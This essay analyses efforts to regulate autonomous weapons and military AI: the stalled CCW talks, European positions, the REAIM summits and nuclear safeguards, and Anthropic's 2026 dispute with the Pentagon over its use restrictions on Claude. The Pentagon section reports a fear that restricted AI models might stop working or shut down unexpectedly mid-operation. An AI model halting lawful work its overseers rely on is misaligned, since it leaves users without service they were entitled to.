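Under the consensus rule, a state that dislikes a proposal need not offer an alternative or find allies. It can say no and wait.

A government that is content with the existing law loses little by waiting, because that law remains if the talks collapse. The treaty's supporters had more to lose in November, because the GGE's old mandate ended in 2026 and without a decision they would have had no group. So they made one concession after another, while Russia had little reason to make any. The number of supporters hardly mattered, and the bargaining could have gone the same way if 120 states had wanted a protocol.

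The supporters' only real threat is to leave the talks and write a treaty elsewhere. That threat is hard to make for anyone who, like the Swiss diplomat Reto Wollenmann, values the CCW as one of the last places where the United States, China and Russia still work together on humanitarian law. WOZ reports that on the Monday evening Wollenmann was already showing colleagues a compromise on his phone. It would have opened the way to negotiations and left the choice between a legal and a political agreement for later. The final decision postpones that choice but does not open the way to negotiations.

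### Germany between a declaration and a ban

Germany has wanted to restrict autonomous weapons for years but has not always wanted a treaty. When the GGE first met in 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration as a middle way between governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted no new rules. States would affirm that humans must be able to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force and must keep sufficient control over the weapons they use. A code of conduct could follow the declaration.

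A year later Foreign Minister Heiko Maas asked the UN General Assembly to help ban fully autonomous weapons before it was too late. The 2018 coalition agreement had promised the same, using the verb *ächten*, which can mean either to outlaw or to condemn. A government could therefore claim to be working towards an *Ächtung* while offering only a declaration. Critics who wanted Berlin to back a ban treaty objected to this gap between the minister's speech and the diplomats' proposal.

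In 2021, Fichtlscherer and colleagues agreed with the critics on the main point by calling for a legally binding agreement. Rosert argued for such an agreement, and Meier only co-signed the preface.

Germany has since moved towards the two-tier approach, which it set out with six other European states in 2022 and again with a partly different group in 2024. The first tier would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and outside a responsible chain of command. The second covers all other weapons with autonomous functions. States could keep these, but would have to limit their targets, area and duration of use, and train the people in charge.

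The tiered approach is attractive because governments don't have to define a single line between good and bad autonomy. But its first tier may ban almost nothing. No army wants a weapon that escapes its own chain of command, so armies would give up nothing by accepting a ban on such weapons. The ban would probably not cover the Ukrainian drones in "Terminator Mode", because soldiers chose the area and sent them there. The ICRC's much stricter version would forbid those drones if their software was meant to attack people, as well as any drone whose behaviour its users cannot predict.

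### Where European states differ

European governments broadly share the two-tier idea but disagree about how much to ban and how long to wait for the great powers. Austria, Belgium and Ireland wanted a protocol drafted within a year. Germany was not among the seven sponsors of that proposal, though this alone does not show how it viewed the 2028 deadline that most states supported. It is willing to work with the more impatient countries on details. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a paper on bias in autonomous weapons that Germany submitted with Canada, Costa Rica, Ireland, Mexico and Panama. The last three later joined the group of seven.

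Austria has also done the most to bring the subject to forums outside the CCW, through the Vienna conference and the first General Assembly resolution in 2023. The Dutch and the Swiss, as chairs of the GGE and of the review conference, have worked to keep all countries in the talks.

Outside the negotiations, Germany contributes through a series of conferences called "Rethinking Arms Control", which the Foreign Office began in 2019. Meier praises its "pioneering role" in studying how new technology affects arms control. He thinks the meetings let experts and officials examine AI and weapons of mass destruction systematically, and that an agreement among them on "guardrails and speed bumps" would be an important step. He wrote this for one of the conferences, so his praise is probably partly courtesy to the host. Such conferences can prepare a common position, but a lack of ideas about guardrails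 was not the problem in November.

### What Europeans can do before 2028

Meier's 2020 brief, *Yes, we can?*, gives no specific advice on autonomous weapons, but two of his other texts are relevant to the choice European governments now face. In 2013 he observed that the bans on mines and cluster munitions succeeded because willing states bypassed the consensus rule. Løvold draws the same conclusion from the November conference and wants states to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

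The Arms Trade Treaty, which Meier also discussed in 2013, is a precedent for adopting a treaty without consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it in March 2013 at a UN conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by a large majority. If the GGE produces a good text by 2028 and one or two states refuse to adopt it, supporters could do the same.

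There might be enough votes for a treaty. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's members to start negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. However, the vote was for negotiations inside the CCW, so it does not show how many of the 163 states would join a treaty that the main military powers reject.

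A treaty that binds a country but not its neighbours raises a serious question for states near Russia. 日本時事新聞 makes the same point about Japan, which would be bound by a protocol that did not cover its neighbours' weapons. In Europe the mine ban already faces this problem. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack and Russia had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons would ask the same governments to give up something that their most likely opponent is already using in Ukraine. Meier's point that such treaties put pressure on outsiders is still true, but these withdrawals show that outsiders can also put pressure on members to leave.

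In 2022, Meier and colleagues advised Germany to state which military options it would give up. This advice is easier to follow, because Germany needs nobody's consent. It could declare, for instance, that it will not acquire autonomous weapons that target people, and invite other European governments to do the same. These governments would give up less than under a broad ban, since they could keep systems that defend against missiles and drones. They could also bring a common position to the GGE in March.

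## Political declarations, great-power agreements and company restraint

Most of the steps Meier recommended in 2024 need no treaty, so no government in Geneva can veto them. His commentary for the European Leadership Network discusses declarations, summits, reviews and pledges, which he hopes can become part of a broader system of rules. Some of these measures have since lost the support of the great powers, and others seem never to have started.

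### Declarations and summits

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is an American initiative. Governments that endorse it promise to apply ten measures in their own armed forces. These include checking that their uses of AI are lawful, having senior officials oversee the riskiest systems, testing each system for a well-defined purpose and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

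Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the Declaration was unveiled in The Hague on 16 February 2023, and that the American vice president announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November. Meier wrongly writes that states agreed on it in Washington in September 2023. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports that 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024 and that the endorsing states met to plan three working groups.

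The Declaration covers more than the Geneva talks do. Steene, a Pentagon adviser who helped to develop it, and Jenks explain that it applies to all military AI, including software that only advises commanders. It therefore covers targeting software that falls outside the experts' description of an autonomous weapon. Under the Declaration, a country's own defence staff should be able to audit its systems, but Steene and Jenks add that outsiders get no such right. A rival would therefore learn little about whether an AI system serves early warning or attack planning, which is the uncertainty that worries Meier.

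The final text also does not mention nuclear weapons. The February 2023 version included a line on keeping humans in control of decisions about their use, but the United States dropped it before the endorsements in November.

Meier also hoped that the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started, could help set the rules. Each summit has ended with a non-binding document. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, compares the support for all three documents. The table's 2026 figure comes from the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration*, which lists the endorsing states.

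| Summit | Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | No | No |

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the Spanish summit signed the document there, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, so ten more have joined since. The 45 endorsing states include Germany and three nuclear powers: France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The document's twenty principles resemble those in the American Declaration, yet the United States refused to sign. Its refusal to endorse such similar principles suggests that it is unlikely to put much effort into promoting its own.

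An expert commission for the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The summit left this recommendation out. RSIS considered the omission unsurprising because in 2025 every nuclear-armed state had voted against or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. The three nuclear-armed states that endorsed the summit's document could do so without accepting any limit on their arsenals.

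The Pact for the Future, a UN document on global cooperation, also turned out weaker than Meier had hoped. He praised its first draft, which would have committed governments to develop "norms, rules and principles" for military AI. The version they adopted in September 2024 commits them only to keep assessing the risks and opportunities. Still, the subject has stayed on the UN's agenda through General Assembly resolutions that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2024 and 2025. The second called for three days of informal talks in Geneva, which were planned for June 2026.

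### Steps for the nuclear powers

Meier wants the nuclear powers to conduct failsafe reviews, in which a government examines whether it could keep control of its nuclear weapons at all times, even with AI in the system. A review could show, for example, that two warning systems that seem independent rely on the same satellite. It could also test what operators do when the software is wrong. Failsafe reviews are among the easiest items on Meier's list because a government can conduct one without anyone's agreement and keep the results secret. However, a secret review does little to reassure a rival. Congress ordered an American review of this kind in 2021, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still arguing for such reviews in September 2026.

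He also suggests that nuclear powers pledge not to use AI to interfere with an adversary's nuclear command and control. A government that fears losing contact with its forces in the first minutes of a war has a reason to launch early, and the pledge is meant to remove that fear. No nuclear power appears to have made such a pledge.

The pledge would be hard to trust because nobody could verify it in advance. Armed forces also often use the same satellites and radio links for conventional and nuclear messages, so an attack on one kind of communication can disrupt the other. Limiting the pledge to AI is also odd, since an attack that cuts a president off from the missile forces is just as dangerous without AI. A pledge against interference by any means would make more sense, though it would require armed forces to give up much more.

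Meier thinks an understanding between the United States and China on the misuse of military AI would do more than any other measure to slow the AI race. He found it hopeful that presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to intensify their consultations on AI and other issues. In June 2024 he complained that China had since hesitated to hold such talks. This was a little unfair, because officials from both countries had met in Geneva the month before to discuss the risks of AI.

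Biden and Xi's statement of November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons is the closest anyone has come to what Meier wanted. But it covers only that decision, and Biden left office two months later. A new president can choose how far to follow a joint statement. In A Coruña, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China's delegate promised to "deepen practical cooperation", but neither China nor the United States signed the declaration.

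An agreement between the two powers would matter more than another forty signatures from smaller states, because each power can cite the other as a reason not to hold back. The same rivalry makes an agreement hard to reach, and Meier gives no reason in his list why either would now accept limits it had avoided before.

### Meier's case against the companies

In June 2026 Meier turned from governments to companies. In his second European Leadership Network commentary, "Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI? Count the private sector out", he responded to a Vatican event held two weeks earlier, on 25 May, at which Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching document of high authority) about AI. One of the speakers was Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who leads its research into what happens inside AI models.

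The encyclical covers subjects from jobs to war. According to Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026), in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death.’*, the Pope declares it "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. Meier highlights the Pope's three proposed criteria for the use of force: somebody must be personally responsible, ethical reflection must come before speed and efficiency (a "moral timeframe"), and armed forces must have effective means of identifying and protecting civilians.

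The second criterion goes furthest beyond what governments have accepted in Geneva. The experts' September report recommends that states limit how long a weapon operates, but a limit on duration doesn't give anyone time to think before an attack. An army that followed the Pope's criterion would sometimes have to delay a strike that its software would allow sooner, and perhaps miss the target.

Meier compares Olah with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, some of whom warned politicians about the atomic bombs they had built. Robert Oppenheimer used his prestige in Washington to promote plans for controlling the weapons. Meier thinks the Vatican event could have been an "Oppenheimer moment" for Olah, a chance to accept that companies are responsible for the dangers of AI and to say what they would do about them.

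Meier thinks Olah did the reverse. Olah blamed incentives such as money and ambition, left it to people outside the companies to insist on the right thing, and asked the Church to deal with the damage. Meier finds it most telling that Olah said nothing about war, though he concedes that Olah had only seven minutes to answer a 42,000-word encyclical. He still concludes that governments, and legislators in particular, must impose rules on all the companies if one that presents itself as more responsible than its rivals will not help.

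### What Olah said

The transcript that Anthropic (2026) published partly supports Meier. Olah says that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing", and that good intentions don't free anyone from them. He therefore wants "people outside those incentives" (Meier slightly misquotes this as "the incentives") to watch the companies closely. But Meier leaves out that Olah names governments, alongside religious communities, civil society and scholars, among those who should "push events in a better direction".

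The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* presents the speech as a call for outside oversight. That is kinder than Meier's reading but goes a little too far. Olah asks for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing", but never for regulation. Critics can embarrass a company but, unlike regulators, cannot stop it from selling a product. Meier could have built a better case on this difference. If the incentives are as powerful as Olah says, criticism will often be too weak to overcome them, so Olah's own premise leads to binding rules.

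Meier is less fair in his discussion of the Church. He presents "These are not questions a lab can answer" as Olah's reply to the Pope's warning that AI products exploit human weakness. Olah was asking what a good life would look like for people and families in a world full of AI, though he had just mentioned parents' worries about their children's minds. It is reasonable to say that a company should not settle that question alone. Meier's complaint is more justified when Olah says of sharing AI's gains with poor countries, "We do not have a mechanism for this", since companies could at least propose one.

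Olah indeed said nothing about war, though he came close when he mentioned "geopolitical pressure". Meier wonders whether this was because Anthropic had supported the American war against Iran or because it wanted to do business with the Pentagon again, but he offers no evidence for either. The company was also suing the government over military use of its models at the time, which is reason enough for a co-founder to avoid the subject in public.

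The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't support Meier's conclusion. By his own account, the atomic scientists failed. They had courage and access to power, but the governments they advised built more bombs anyway. This is a good reason not to rely on conscientious insiders, but an equally good reason to doubt that governments will act on a warning. The history of the 1940s suggests that the speech Meier wanted Olah to give would have changed little.

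### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its co-founder's speech. Albon's *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won Pentagon contracts in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. The military could not use its model Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or for "mass surveillance of Americans", according to a court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

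In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept this term. Amodei refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the Defense Department's systems a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

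Meier writes that the Pentagon wanted the company to abandon all its principles on human control. This overstates the demand, which still excluded unlawful uses. But the practical difference may be small, because a fully autonomous weapon can be lawful under IHL and the United States has opposed any new law that would change this. Like the talks in Geneva, the dispute was about whether existing law is enough.

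Each side has a serious argument. Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon fears that a supplier's restrictions could make a model stop working mid-operation. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers added that AI models are too large and opaque for the department to inspect as it would hardware. Democratic accountability also counts in the Pentagon's favour, since voters can remove a government but not the board of a software company.

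The courts have split over two parallel designations of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the government had punished the company for its criticism and had no basis for believing that it would sabotage its model. The Pentagon can still buy from another supplier, as Popular AI points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

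Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the Pentagon has found replacements for Anthropic. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's move against the company. At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the department's AI portal, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). By September, the department was about to move all its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

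So one company did restrain itself, and it estimates that this cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This counts against Meier's suggestion that people in the industry simply disown the consequences of their work. It also supports his title, though for a reason closer to Olah's. One company's refusal achieves little when its competitors are willing to sell, and they have all now seen how much business a company can lose by refusing.

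Anthropic's restraint was also narrow. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) describes close ties between the military and all four firms, including Anthropic. In *The Fog of AI War*, Csernatoni (2026) writes that American forces reportedly used language models in the war against Iran to process satellite images, assess intercepted signals and run battle simulations, but she doesn't say whose models they were. The department's deadline would have let Claude stay in use for months, so Meier may well be right that Anthropic supported the war. The tasks Csernatoni lists would not have broken Anthropic's two prohibitions, and neither would software that suggests targets to an officer who approves them in seconds, or an AI system that warns of incoming missiles.

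### When the regulator is also the customer

Meier promises in his commentary to explain how to prevent a nuclear war caused by AI, but he never explains there how AI would cause one. In his 2024 text, he describes how AI in warning and planning could lower the threshold for nuclear use. In that account, governments make the dangerous choices when they decide whether to put AI into nuclear command, how much time to leave for a decision and what to tell their rivals. A company can refuse to supply the software, but a defence ministry can buy it elsewhere or build its own.

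Meier wants governments to regulate AI in the public interest, as they would any other new technology. The main weakness of this conclusion is that governments are also the customers for military AI, whereas the cars and medicines they regulate are made and used by other people. In the Anthropic case, the government wanted fewer limits than the company did. Meier ends his piece with "Over to you, governments!", which leaves the problem to the same states that blocked a negotiating mandate in Geneva in November.

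The legislators he mentions could solve part of the problem, because a parliament can bind both the companies and the defence ministry. Congress could, for instance, write Anthropic's two prohibitions into law. Every supplier would then work under the same terms, and no firm would lose a contract by insisting on them. Such a law would not remove the fear that China might not adopt the same limits, so the understanding Meier called for in 2024 would still be needed.

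He names no rule of this kind and does not say what Europe should do, even though the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. Csernatoni, by contrast, wants enforceable European limits on development, procurement, export controls and military doctrine, and wants armed forces to accept that some targeting decisions must remain slow. European governments could adopt much of this for their own forces without waiting for the United States, but it would not restrain American or Chinese forces.

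Meier has changed his tone about the industry more than his view of who should govern it. In 2024 he called it "advantageous" for regulation that a few big companies dominated the market, and he noted that some of them probably had more political influence than small states. In 2026 he quotes the Pope's warning that power in the hands of a few "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". He doesn't mention his earlier remark, but the two positions are compatible, because a handful of companies is easier to supervise than thousands even if each is better able to resist supervision.

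Meier has given up hope of cooperation with the companies. In 2024 he endorsed a UN process that would include industry, even though he already expected the companies' safeguards to have gaps and thought they spent too little on safety. Two years later he wants rules imposed on them. The Pentagon dispute suggests that his 2024 point about concentration needs a qualification. Four suppliers are few enough for a government to regulate, but the government can still replace one that refuses its demands.
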